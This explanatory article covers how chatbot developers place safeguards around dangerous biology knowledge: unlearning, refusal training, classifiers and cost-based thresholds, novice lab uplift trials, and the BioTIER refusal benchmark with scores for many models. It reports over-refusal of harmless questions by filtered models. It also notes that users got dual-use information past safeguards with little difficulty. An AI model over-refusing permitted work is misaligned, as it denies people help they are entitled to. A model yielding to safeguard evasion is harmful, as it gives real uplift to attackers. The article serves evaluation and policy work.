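# Everyday knowledge and dangerous technical knowledge in chatbots: where developers place the safeguards

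## Why one model holds both harmless and dangerous knowledge

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions in ordinary language on almost any subject. People use them to revise for a biology exam, make sense of a blood test or plan an experiment. The strongest of the large language models that produce the answers also hold specialist knowledge of viruses, bacteria and toxins, some of which could help someone build a weapon. Developers therefore try to keep chatbots useful to students, patients and scientists while withholding help from attackers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

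### How a model learns biology

A language model starts out as a very large set of numbers, called weights, that encode no knowledge. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, developers run text through the model and have it predict how each passage continues. When a prediction is wrong, the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly, and the predictions improve over billions or trillions of examples. Knowledge builds up as a by-product, without anyone entering facts one by one, because weights that reflect something about measles help the model predict the next words of a textbook chapter on measles.

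In the next stage, post-training, developers train the network further on sample answers and reward the responses that people prefer, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. This stage includes refusal training, which teaches the model itself to decline certain requests. Finally, developers build the model into a product with a chat window, web search and often some filters.

Pre-training doesn't separate medical knowledge from weapons knowledge, because both come from the same literature. Much of the public writing on pathogens is by people trying to cure or prevent disease. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), which includes an experiment in isolating risky knowledge, took its virology text from Europe PMC, a general archive of biomedical and life-science papers.

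The overlap also appears inside a trained network. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) compared two sets of multiple-choice questions: WMDP-Bio, which researchers use as a stand-in for hazardous biology, and the virology questions from MMLU, a standard academic test. They recorded the network's internal activity just before each answer and plotted the questions on a two-dimensional map, with those the network processed similarly placed close together. The two sets did not form clearly separate clusters on the map, as 43% of the ordinary virology questions fell inside the region that held 90% of the hazardous ones. The network may still separate some of these questions along directions that the map leaves out.

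Developers can leave some dangerous documents out of the training text, but the sorting is crude. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Data Filtering* that unwanted passages often sit inside otherwise harmless documents. They cite a biology filter that found 98% of its targets, but only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous, and it removed more than 8% of the training data. Even better sorting would not solve the whole problem, because a worrying capability can emerge from a combination of documents that each look benign, as the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, warns in its brief *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025).

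### No compartment to lock

The same weights in a trained model support both general and hazardous knowledge, so the developer has no separate dangerous part to lock or cut out. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares the model to a glass of water in which green (general knowledge) and red (hazardous knowledge) have mixed.

Some models, called "mixture-of-experts" models, have layers that each contain many sub-networks called experts, and a router sends each piece of text to a few of them. Despite their name, the experts don't divide neatly by subject, such as virology or law. When Jin and colleagues looked for the experts that handled hazardous text most often, they tended to find general-purpose experts that were active on every kind of text.

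Researchers have also tried to delete knowledge after training, using methods known as unlearning. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that changes aimed at hazardous material spread through the shared weights and degrade harmless scientific competence. The deletion also may not last. In tests by Jin and colleagues, a standard unlearning method cut one model's score on WMDP-Bio from 83.2% to 44.1%, but ordinary further training brought it back up to 78.3%, which suggests that most of the knowledge had remained in the model.

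Researchers can deliberately confine hazardous knowledge to a separate part of a model. Jin and colleagues added new experts to existing models, steered the hazardous text into them during further training, and then removed them. The trimmed model scored 32.4% on the same test, where guessing would give about 25%, and rose only to 42.8% after the further training that had undone the older method. Roland and colleagues started earlier, adding small modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a niche programming language during pre-training. The operator can switch each module on or off, so one model could provide virology knowledge to a vaccine laboratory and withhold it from everyone else. These results are promising but still at the research stage, and the largest network that Roland and colleagues trained had 5 billion parameters (another word for weights), which is small for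 a modern chatbot.

### What a model knows and what it may say

A developer who wants a capable chatbot usually ends up with a model that can, under some conditions, produce correct answers the company doesn't want it to give. Most safeguards restrict the model's answers without removing the knowledge behind them. The Frontier Model Forum says that refusal training modifies surface behaviour without altering the underlying capability, and Roland and colleagues say the same of output filters.

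Developers can quickly change what a model is permitted to say, and can set different permissions for different users, whereas removing knowledge from the model removes it for everyone, including vaccine researchers. But a user who gets past the restrictions can still reach the knowledge. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and the download does not include the developer's filters.

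Training a model simply to refuse dangerous questions can also make it refuse harmless ones. Lee and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model this way on hazardous biology questions. Its score on WMDP-Bio fell from 79.2% to 1.9%, as intended, but it also refused 97 of 166 ordinary virology questions. Its average score on harmless exam questions, many of them outside science, dropped from 79.7% to 47.9%. They trained another version to give the hazardous answers when a special marker was present, which only the provider can insert, and to refuse the same questions when it was absent. That version refused 33 of the 166 virology questions. Across 24 training runs, versions that retained more of the hazardous material tended to refuse more selectively. The correlation was moderate (0.54) and all the runs used one model, so the evidence is limited, but it suggests that a model needs some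 grasp of the dangerous answers to recognise which questions call for them.

### Dual-use knowledge

Even a developer with perfect control over what a model says would still have to decide which answers to withhold. Knowledge is *dual-use* when it serves legitimate work but can also cause harm, so a request for it may not show which use is intended. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026), a post about the company's model Claude Fable 5, gives two examples from medicine. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated the toxic components of a snake venom that makes blood pressure crash. Someone who saw the laboratory work without knowing its purpose might think either project was meant to cause harm.

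Anthropic writes that sophisticated actors who intend harm know how to make a dangerous task look like ordinary research. Reading the question more closely therefore helps only to a limited extent, because an honest scientist and a careful impostor may type the same words.

Experts disagree about how much danger is at stake. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that much of the relevant information is already on the internet, though a chatbot can find it faster and fit it to a novice's situation. Some experts think the need for equipment, regulated materials and laboratory skill is still a serious barrier, and trials with novices have begun to test this.

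### Where a developer can act

The Frontier Model Forum's brief sorts the available measures by function, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, names largely the same ones. A developer has five main places to intervene:

- In the training data, the developer can remove hazardous documents before the model learns from them.
- In the model's behaviour, the developer can use refusal training to teach the model to decline certain requests.
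- On requests and answers, the developer can run a classifier, a separate and smaller AI system that reads the text and decides whether to block it.
- At the level of accounts, the developer can watch for patterns over time that no single question would reveal.
- In deciding who gets access, the developer can check users and give some of them fewer restrictions, as OpenAI does for vetted institutions through OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*.

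Developers commonly use refusal training and automated monitoring of requests and answers. The Frontier Model Forum recommends combining several measures, reasoning that each is imperfect but they should not all fail on the same request.

### From a score to a decision

A classifier gives each question a score, which can be read as an estimate of the probability that the question is dangerous. The developer chooses a threshold, and the system blocks questions that score above it.

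A classifier that screens questions can make two kinds of error. A *false positive*, or over-refusal, is a harmless question that the system blocks. A *false negative*, or under-refusal, is a question that the system answers even though the developer's policy rules it out. Lowering the threshold, the score at which the system blocks a question, catches more dangerous questions but also blocks more harmless ones. Raising it does the reverse. To reduce both errors at once, the developer needs a better classifier. Many programs set the threshold at 0.5 by default. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a page in the documentation of the widely used software library scikit-learn, warns that this is most likely not the best setting when one error is worse than the other.

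Questions near the boundary between harmless and dangerous knowledge are the hardest to classify, so a single error rate can mislead. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper on Anthropic's filters, reports that they wrongly flagged 1.5% of questions from a standard chemistry exam and 26% from a graduate-level one. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes, which suggests that some came from limited knowledge of the subject and that more computing power can reduce them.

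### Why most blocked questions are harmless

Because dangerous questions are rare, the problem is worse than these percentages suggest. In a hypothetical example, a chatbot receives 1,000,000 biology questions, of which 20 are dangerous. If its filter catches 95% of the dangerous questions and wrongly blocks 0.4% of the others, it stops 19 dangerous questions and about 4,000 harmless ones.

The filter then blocks 19 dangerous questions and misses one. It also blocks 0.4% of the 999,980 harmless questions, which is about 4,000, or roughly 210 for every dangerous question blocked. If engineers reduced that rate to 0.05% while still catching 19 dangerous questions, the filter would block about 500 harmless ones. That is about 26 for every dangerous question blocked, so a blocked question would still almost certainly be harmless.

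The two error rates are close to real ones. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports 0.38% added refusals of harmless queries for the company's first system and a refusal rate of 0.05% for its successor. But those figures describe chatbot traffic in general. If every question in the example were as hard to judge as the graduate-level chemistry, the filter would wrongly block about 260,000 of them, or nearly 14,000 for each dangerous one it stopped.

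### When blocking is worth it

A ratio of 210 to 1 sounds like a failure. Whether it is one depends on what each error costs, and statisticians have a standard rule for this. Let *p* be the probability that a question is dangerous, *C*<sub>block</sub> the cost of blocking a harmless question, and *C*<sub>harm</sub> the cost of answering a dangerous one. Blocking is a mistake only if the question is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *C*<sub>block</sub>. Answering is a mistake only if the question is dangerous, so its expected cost is *p* × *C*<sub>harm</sub>. Blocking is the cheaper choice when

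$$p > \frac{C_{\text{block}}}{C_{\text{block}} + C_{\text{harm}}}$$

The threshold is one half if a false alarm and a missed danger are equally bad, and it drops towards zero if a missed danger is far worse. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the example of a bank, which can be rational to turn down a large card payment even when the payment is most likely legitimate. *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008) gives the example of airport security, which searches a great many innocent passengers because failing to find a bomb is so much worse.

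Now put invented costs on the chatbot. Let a wrong block cost 1 unit and a missed danger 100,000. The threshold is then 1/100,001, or about 0.001%. Consider a question that is 99.99% certain to be harmless. Answering it has an expected cost of 10 units (one chance in 10,000 of losing 100,000), and blocking it costs about 1. The rule favours the block. For the million questions as a whole, the sums look like this:

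| Policy | Dangerous questions answered | Harmless questions blocked | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 20 | 0 | 2,000,000 |
| Filter with 0.4% wrong blocks | 1 | about 4,000 | about 104,000 |
| Filter with 0.05% wrong blocks | 1 | about 500 | about 100,500 |
| Block everything | 0 | 999,980 | 999,980 |

Without a filter, blocking the whole subject does half as much harm as answering every question. Anthropic reasoned similarly when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked, though it published no such figures. A decent filter does far less harm than either approach.

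In the filter rows, nearly all the remaining harm comes from the single dangerous question that got through, so cutting the wrong blocks from 4,000 to 500 barely reduces the total. With these weights, a developer should accept up to 100,000 additional wrong blocks to catch that last question. This is the argument for a *safety margin*, a band of probably harmless requests that the developer blocks as a precaution.

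This comparison depends on counting a missed danger as 100,000 units of harm, which is a guess, as any figure for a catastrophe that has not happened must be. If a missed danger counts as 100 units instead, answering everything does 2,000 units of harm, while the filter with 0.4% wrong blocks does about 4,100, more than it prevents. The filter with 0.05% wrong blocks is still worth using, at about 600. Developers who agree on how well a classifier performs can therefore disagree about whether to use it, because they estimate the harm of a missed danger differently.

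The rule also needs accurate probability estimates, and Ling and Sheng note that some classifiers rank examples well without providing them. With a threshold of one in 100,000, checking the estimates would take hundreds of thousands of questions with known answers, including enough dangerous ones for a reliable count. Treating every missed danger as equally harmful is another simplification, since some biology is far more hazardous than the rest. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of model refusals, sorts questions into tiers to account for this.

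A person whose question is blocked may find the answer elsewhere, either online or from another company's model of similar ability with no safeguards. *C*<sub>harm</sub> should therefore count only the harm that the block prevents. If nine in ten would-be attackers got the same help from another source, the 100,000 in the example would shrink to 10,000 and the threshold would rise tenfold. The important measure for dangerous questions is *uplift*, which is how much better a person does a task with the AI than with the other resources available. A wrong block also does less damage when a student can open a textbook, or when the developer uses *fallback* and passes the flagged question to a less capable model to answer instead.

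## Does the knowledge help in a laboratory? Trials with novices

A model may answer virology questions well and still be little help to someone who has never held a pipette. In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, directly measured how much chatbots help beginners in a laboratory. It recruited 153 beginners, gave them eight weeks in a laboratory and let half of them use chatbots.

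### Eight weeks at the bench

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 153 participants. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet, and the organisers blocked chatbots on their devices. Everyone first took a four-hour course in using language models. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the results reflect what they could contribute without that protection.

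Over 39 four-hour sessions, each person worked alone on five tasks: accurate pipetting, cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), assembling DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA. Together these tasks model the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The organisers set goals but gave no instructions, so participants had to find their own methods and choose materials from a stock list that included irrelevant ones. They could repeat a task as often as they liked.

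Hong and colleagues registered the design before the work began, and the analysis plan before they learned who was in which group. This made it hard to choose a measure afterwards because it gave a favourable result. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them, but participants knew their own group because chatbot access cannot be hidden from the person using it.

The main measure was completion of the three middle tasks, the core of the workflow. Four people with models managed it, and five without.

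| Measure | With models | Internet only | Ratio | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | 0.759 |
| Succeeded at cell culture, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | 0.059 |
| Succeeded at cell culture, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | 0.025 |

The P value is the chance of a result at least this favourable to the models if they made no difference. Researchers conventionally look for a value below 0.05. Only the last row meets that threshold, and it leaves out 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions. It is also one of many comparisons, and with enough comparisons one will fall below 0.05 by luck.

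The models look more helpful when partial progress is counted. Hong and colleagues split the four later tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. That group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner.

Participants with models sent an average of 23 prompts a day, yet both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource. Between weeks two and eight, participants with models came to find them less helpful, while those without became more convinced that a chatbot would have helped.

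### What nine completions can show

Nine completions are too few for a precise comparison. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting a beginner's chances by about three quarters or multiplying them by about two and a half. The group with models would have been ahead if two more of its members had finished.

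The organisers had expected far more people to finish. They planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with models would complete the core tasks. Subject experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) guessed 12% and 27%. Given the internet group's actual success rate of 6.6%, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the rate to about 12%.

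Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in one statistical model, which gave a 1.4-fold increase in success on a typical task, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They turned to this analysis because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the registered one. It is still probably the best single estimate from the trial, and it most likely reflects some help from the chatbot, but not a great deal.

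Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that if a future repeat of the trial found fivefold uplift, forecasters would associate it with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The pooled estimate suggests that a fivefold effect from mid-2025 models is unlikely. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, wrote in a post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, that the result surprised most experts and led several people to lower their risk estimates somewhat.

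A real attempt would be harder than the trial in some ways and could be easier in others. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and did not ask participants to combine the tasks into one continuous project. An attacker starting from nothing would not have these advantages. But an attacker might have more than eight weeks, stronger motivation and more practice at getting useful answers from a chatbot. In the trial, 40% of the participants with access to models never uploaded an image, although a photograph can be useful when an experiment goes wrong.

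### Tests that need no laboratory

Much of the concern about chatbots and virology is based on written tests, the best known of which is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* describes it as a response to the question of whether advanced models could enable malicious actors to do dangerous virology work. The test has 322 questions about practical laboratory virology, many with images, and focuses on troubleshooting failed experiments. SecureBio, the biosecurity group that built it, chose methods with dual-use potential and left out general molecular biology and overtly hazardous material.

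The format is harder than ordinary multiple choice because each question has four to ten statements and the candidate has to identify every correct one. Someone guessing at random would get at most about one question in 16 right.

Experts find the test hard too. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialities, according to *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), a review for the research group Epoch AI. The images don't seem to be the reason, since experts scored 21.1% on the text-only questions (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). In early 2025 OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94% of the experts. By April 2026 a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 had scored 52.0%, and SecureBio reported that it had beaten every expert who took the test.

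A high score on a written test shows that a model can answer a specialist's well-formed question. Hong and colleagues suggest this is one reason the written tests and the laboratory results differ. Experts wrote the test questions in technical language, but a beginner may not know what to ask, or may not notice that an answer is wrong.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring uplift by testing people who used models, rather than models alone. ("In silico" means on a computer.) They gave novices questions and programming tasks from eight sets, including the VCT, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some participants could consult several models, and others had only the internet. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three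 of the four sets for which expert scores were available.

The multiple is large partly because the starting point was so low. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical commentary, puts accuracy at about 5% without models and 17% with them, a rise of 12 percentage points that still leaves most answers wrong. The sample was also small. Ten people from outside the sciences did the six question-and-answer sets, alternating between working with and without models, and another 47 with programming experience did the other two. Some participants had worked with language models professionally, so they were new to biology but not necessarily to chatbots.

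Zhang and colleagues also found that the models alone often scored higher than the novices who used them, so on many of these questions a novice could have done better by copying the model's answer. This makes the study less independent of the VCT than it first appears, because people who consult a model that can pass a test will tend to do better on that test. In a laboratory, novices can't simply copy an answer; they have to do physical work, such as keeping cells alive. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* compares the two studies and suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work.

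In the computer study, almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information from the models, despite the safeguards in place.

### Which tests are informative

Ho and Berg looked at the biological risk tests of eight AI developers a few months before models began to outscore every expert on the VCT. They considered the VCT substantially more informative than the two other common tests, WMDP-Bio, which resembles a textbook quiz on hazardous topics, and LAB-Bench, which covers general research skills. Part of LAB-Bench asks models to find errors deliberately inserted into published laboratory protocols. Ho and Berg doubt that this shows much, because a real attacker could look up the correct version.

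More generally, they argue that a model that does badly on these tests probably adds little risk, but one that does well might add a lot or hardly any, because no written test captures the complications of real work. The tests were therefore reassuring while models were weak, and have become harder to interpret as models have improved.

Ho and Berg also criticized tests that developers run privately and describe only in outline. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reported a trial in which people with internet access alone scored 25%. One of its thresholds for concern was a fivefold improvement, which would mean a score of 125% if taken literally. The scoring may allow for this, but Anthropic did not publish enough for an outsider to tell. Some secrecy is reasonable because a detailed description could help an attacker, but Ho and Berg think developers could safely disclose more.

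They concluded that the tests gave no strong evidence that chatbots enable amateurs to build biological weapons, but that nobody could rule it out. They thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding protections as a precaution, and they called for trials in real laboratories. Active Site then ran one, which cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year. *BioTIER* argues that such trials are too slow, expensive and constrained by ethics to replace written tests that developers can run on every model.

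### Is skill the real barrier?

People who doubt that chatbots add much danger usually point to *tacit knowledge*, know-how that people learn by doing and seldom write down. A protocol may tell a beginner to keep a sample sterile or to check that the cells look healthy, but keeping a sample sterile takes practice and judging cells takes a trained eye. If a lack of such skill is what stops most would-be attackers, extra information will not help them much. The trial offers some support for this. The models scored well on written tests, but very few participants finished the core tasks, and participants preferred videos, which let them watch someone's hands.

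In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, published by SecureBio in October 2026, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak reply that the term lumps together skills of very different difficulty. A beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with a supervisor, or in weeks without one. Learning to adapt a protocol to local conditions takes months or years, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They accept that expert judgement is a real obstacle, but argue that basic competence is not, and that some harmful outcomes would require little more than basic competence. As evidence, they cite the 131,500 biology degrees awarded in the United States in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter an international genetic engineering competition each year.

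However, most of those students had teachers, unlike the people in the trial. The trial's results partly fit both sides' arguments. More than half of the internet group succeeded at cell culture, which the organisers had expected to be difficult because people normally learn it from a mentor. But almost no one completed the whole sequence.

A reanalysis of the trial poses more of a problem for the sceptics. To assemble DNA, participants first had to choose the right starting materials, which takes a computer but no manual skill. In the original coding, 56 people in the group with models chose correctly but only 12 went on to produce the right DNA, which suggested that the rest had failed at the manual work. For *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, published in November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from SecureBio and the research institute RAND, rechecked the chat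 transcripts and laboratory notebooks. They found that many of the 56 had ordered several materials, only some of them correct, and then used the wrong ones. By the final attempt, only 29 people had a plan that could have worked.

The success rate at the bench was therefore 12 out of 29, or 41%, whereas the original coding had implied 21%. The 29 may have been more skilled or more careful than the rest, so the others might not have done as well with a correct plan. If they had, about 25 people would have succeeded at this task instead of 12. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had often given wrong advice, and that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. Newer models also cope better with badly worded questions, which matters for beginners.

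So part of the apparent skill barrier was a lack of good information, which better models can supply. But the reanalysis covers only one task and does not show how many people would have finished all three.

Beginners may also be the wrong people to study. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that users with some university training in biology could gain more than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. Hong and colleagues saw no sign that prior experience changed how much participants benefited in cell culture, but nearly all of their participants had very little experience. Righetti wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts now, but expects them to be much harder to run, because experts are hard to recruit and success at original research is hard to define.

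### Newer models

Participants in the trial mostly used models available in June 2025. GPT-5 arrived on day 28 of the study and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, and several generations of models have followed. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers an OpenAI model that went to a limited set of trusted organisations in June 2026. With OpenAI's filters switched off, the model scored higher than any human expert on all four of SecureBio's knowledge tests. It scored about 54% on the VCT without Codex, OpenAI's software for running the model as an agent. It scored 68% on World-Class Bio, which tests knowledge that only a handful of specialists have.

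The model could also carry out long computer tasks. When SecureBio asked it to rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers describing them, its versions recovered 82% of the originals' performance on average. SecureBio's scientists found that a version of the model without refusal training gave experts meaningful help on dual-use tasks, although the experts still had to guide it because its judgement was limited.

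None of this measures what a beginner could do at the bench with such a model. In 2025, models were already ahead of nearly all the experts on written tests while beginners still failed, and the written scores have since risen by much less than that gap. The reanalysis is a better reason to expect more uplift now, because it identifies particular mistakes that held people back and that newer models avoid. It would be good to have more of this evidence from other organizations, because SecureBio built the VCT, contributed to the computer study and the reanalysis, and published the case against relying on tacit knowledge.

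Righetti proposes laboratory trials about every six months, which would be used to check the quicker tests that developers apply to each new model. Four new frontier models came out during Active Site's trial, so any trial will be out of date by the time it is published. He also argues that companies should build safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them, because good classifiers take months to develop and early use helps developers block fewer harmless requests by mistake. Waiting for the next trial is tolerable only if the developer can tighten the safeguards afterwards, which it cannot do once people have downloaded the model.

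## BioTIER: sorting biology questions into three tiers

Companies differ widely on which biology questions are dangerous enough to block. In July 2026 SecureBio published its own proposal, *BioTIER* (Biological Targeted Information for Exclusion and Refusal), with 542 questions for testing whether a model follows it. SecureBio sorted the questions into three tiers by how much harm an answer could do and how much legitimate science depends on it.

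| Tier | Questions | What it covers | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | The few topics that could contribute most to a catastrophic attack | Nobody in general use |
| Biomedical Dual-Use Research of Concern | 149 | Research methods with clear potential for misuse, such as general techniques for engineering viruses | Verified researchers |
| Related Biology | 144 | Ordinary biology, and harmless questions about dangerous subjects | Everyone |

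The Catastrophe Avoidance tier covers a tiny fraction of biology. SecureBio wants developers to refuse questions in this tier and remove the material from their training data. It would exempt only specially vetted biosecurity researchers, who need to check whether the removal worked.

The dual-use tier contains methods that many laboratories need, such as ways to measure how much virus is in a sample. A chatbot should decline these questions from a member of the public but answer them for a scientist whose identity and institution the developer has verified. Across this tier and the Catastrophe Avoidance tier, 174 questions about pathogens and toxins on official control lists have an extra label. A developer could use the label to give verified researchers most of the dual-use material while still withholding answers about the smallpox virus, for example. SecureBio admits that verification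 is difficult, because people can share login details and proof of identity does not show what someone intends.

For testing, SecureBio combines these two tiers into a set of 398 restricted questions that a chatbot should decline to answer when an unverified person asks.

### Harmless questions about dangerous subjects

The Related Biology tier has 24 themes with six questions each. Fourteen of the themes are ordinary subjects such as immunology, biochemistry and stem cells. One question comes from a scientist whose experiment keeps yielding no DNA, and who has tried two fixes and wants to know what to try next.

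SecureBio calls the other ten themes, which contain 60 questions in total, "close-to-boundary". These questions are harmless, but their topics are close to dangerous ones. One asks how to tell antibodies produced by a vaccine from those left by an infection, and another asks which cell-death pathways viruses usually activate. Others deal with epidemiology, disease surveillance, vaccines and the diplomatic history of biological weapons.

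SecureBio deliberately included these questions to mark both sides of the line between safe and dangerous. Without them, a filter that blocked anything touching on pathogens or weapons would score well on both halves of the test, because it would catch nearly all the restricted questions and let through every question about enzymes and stem cells. That filter would be useless to a medical student, and with the 60 extra questions it could let through at most 84 of the 144 harmless ones, or 58%.

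SecureBio often draws the line between understanding a subject and having working instructions. It classes the history and politics of past weapons programmes as harmless, but puts their technical records in the Catastrophe Avoidance tier. It also classes a general explanation of laboratory biosafety levels as harmless, but puts ready-made templates for a laboratory's safety paperwork in the dual-use tier. Restricting the templates is debatable, since a student who has just joined a laboratory might well ask a chatbot for one.

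### How SecureBio wrote and scored the test

Fifteen specialists with doctorates in fields such as virology, microbiology and biosecurity wrote all the questions by hand. Each question went through three rounds of expert review, and the reviewers had to agree before SecureBio accepted it. SecureBio then used language models to rate the questions for detail, originality, practicality and assumed skill level. It looked for gaps in coverage and had the specialists write more questions to fill them.

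The writers varied tone, length and directness so that a model could not do well just by reacting to alarming words. Some questions are casual, others are academic, and some name no pathogen. The harmless questions still tend to be shorter, less unusual and more conceptual than the restricted ones, mainly because many of them are close-to-boundary questions, which are deliberately general. A model may therefore get some help from style alone. The test also has relatively few long, practical questions from working scientists, which are probably the easiest harmless questions to mistake for dangerous ones, so high scores on the harmless set may slightly overstate how well a model handles harmless questions.

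Between April and June 2026, SecureBio put the questions to 52 models from ten developers, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.8. It asked each question in a new conversation, without tools and with the model's reasoning set high where possible. Because a model's answers can vary, SecureBio asked each model every question ten times and averaged the results, collecting more than 280,000 responses in total.

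A program checks each response for an *API-level block*, which comes from the provider's filters and is identified by a code the provider returns. (An API is the interface through which other software sends requests to a model.) A block counts as a refusal. If there is no block, a jury of three small language models, one each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, reads the response and decides by majority vote whether it is a refusal. The three agreed on about 96% of the responses they judged. If a response is empty, the jury judges the model's reasoning instead, or the response counts as a refusal if the reasoning is unavailable.

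The jury checks only whether the response gives the specific thing the question asked for. It counts a partial answer, or a full answer surrounded by warnings, as an answer. If the model offers general background instead of the requested detail, the jury records a refusal, which counts as a success on a restricted question and a failure on a harmless one.

### Results for 52 models

Refusal rates on the restricted questions varied widely, with DeepSeek-V3.1 refusing 5.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refusing 96.4%. Most models scored above 98% on the harmless questions, and only a small group, nearly all Claude models, refused a substantial number of them. The table shows eight of the 52 models and gives a range where the paper describes a group of models together.

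| Model | Restricted questions refused | Harmless questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.5% | 78.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 86–89% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 95–98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 98–100% |
| GPT-oss 120B (open-weight) | 47.1% | 98–100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 98–100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (open-weight) | 5.6% | 98–100% |

Refusal rates vary partly because developers deliberately choose which models to protect. Eight Claude models refused more than 90% of the restricted questions, but the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 refused only 41.1%, because Anthropic reserves its strongest safeguards for its most capable models. Newer models from Google and OpenAI also refused more than older ones. Google's Gemini 2.5 models refused roughly one restricted question in ten, while its Gemini 3 models refused about half. OpenAI's models became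 similarly stricter between the GPT-4 and GPT-5 generations.

BioTIER's mix of questions differs from that of normal conversation, so Sonnet 4.6's score of 76.3% does not mean that it turns away a quarter of ordinary biology students. SecureBio picked 60 of the 144 harmless questions because they are hard to judge, and such questions are much rarer in normal conversation. Restricted questions are even more over-represented, outnumbering the harmless ones by almost three to one.

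No open-weight model came close to the strictest closed ones. OpenAI's GPT-oss 120B scored highest, at 47.1%. Without a provider's filters, such a model has to refuse through its training alone. Some newer open-weight models have scored higher. In November 2026 the AI company Reflection ran the same questions on 13 open-weight models for its *Beam Model Technical Report*. Muse Glimmer refused 77.1% of the restricted questions, Reflection's Beam 64.6% and GPT-oss 120B 61.3%. The other ten refused 35.9% or less.

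The same model, GPT-oss 120B, gained 14 points between the two tests, most likely because the two organisations ran the test differently. Reflection asked each question three times instead of ten and used a different jury, which included GPT-oss 120B itself. Muse Glimmer's 77.1% therefore can't be compared directly with the scores in the table, and a ten-point gap between scores from different laboratories may mean very little.

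### The same model a few weeks later

While SecureBio was finishing the paper, it repeated the test on four leading models from four developers, using the same questions and scoring. Three of the four had changed considerably.

| Model | Restricted questions refused, May 2026 | Restricted questions refused, 2 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
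| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |

Chance is unlikely to explain these changes, because each figure averages ten runs of 398 questions. Gemini's results apparently changed because Google put a new or stricter filter around the model. None of its refusals in May were API-level blocks, and almost all of them in July were. GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 moved in the other direction, and their changes ran across many themes, which fits a general loosening better than the repair of one fault.

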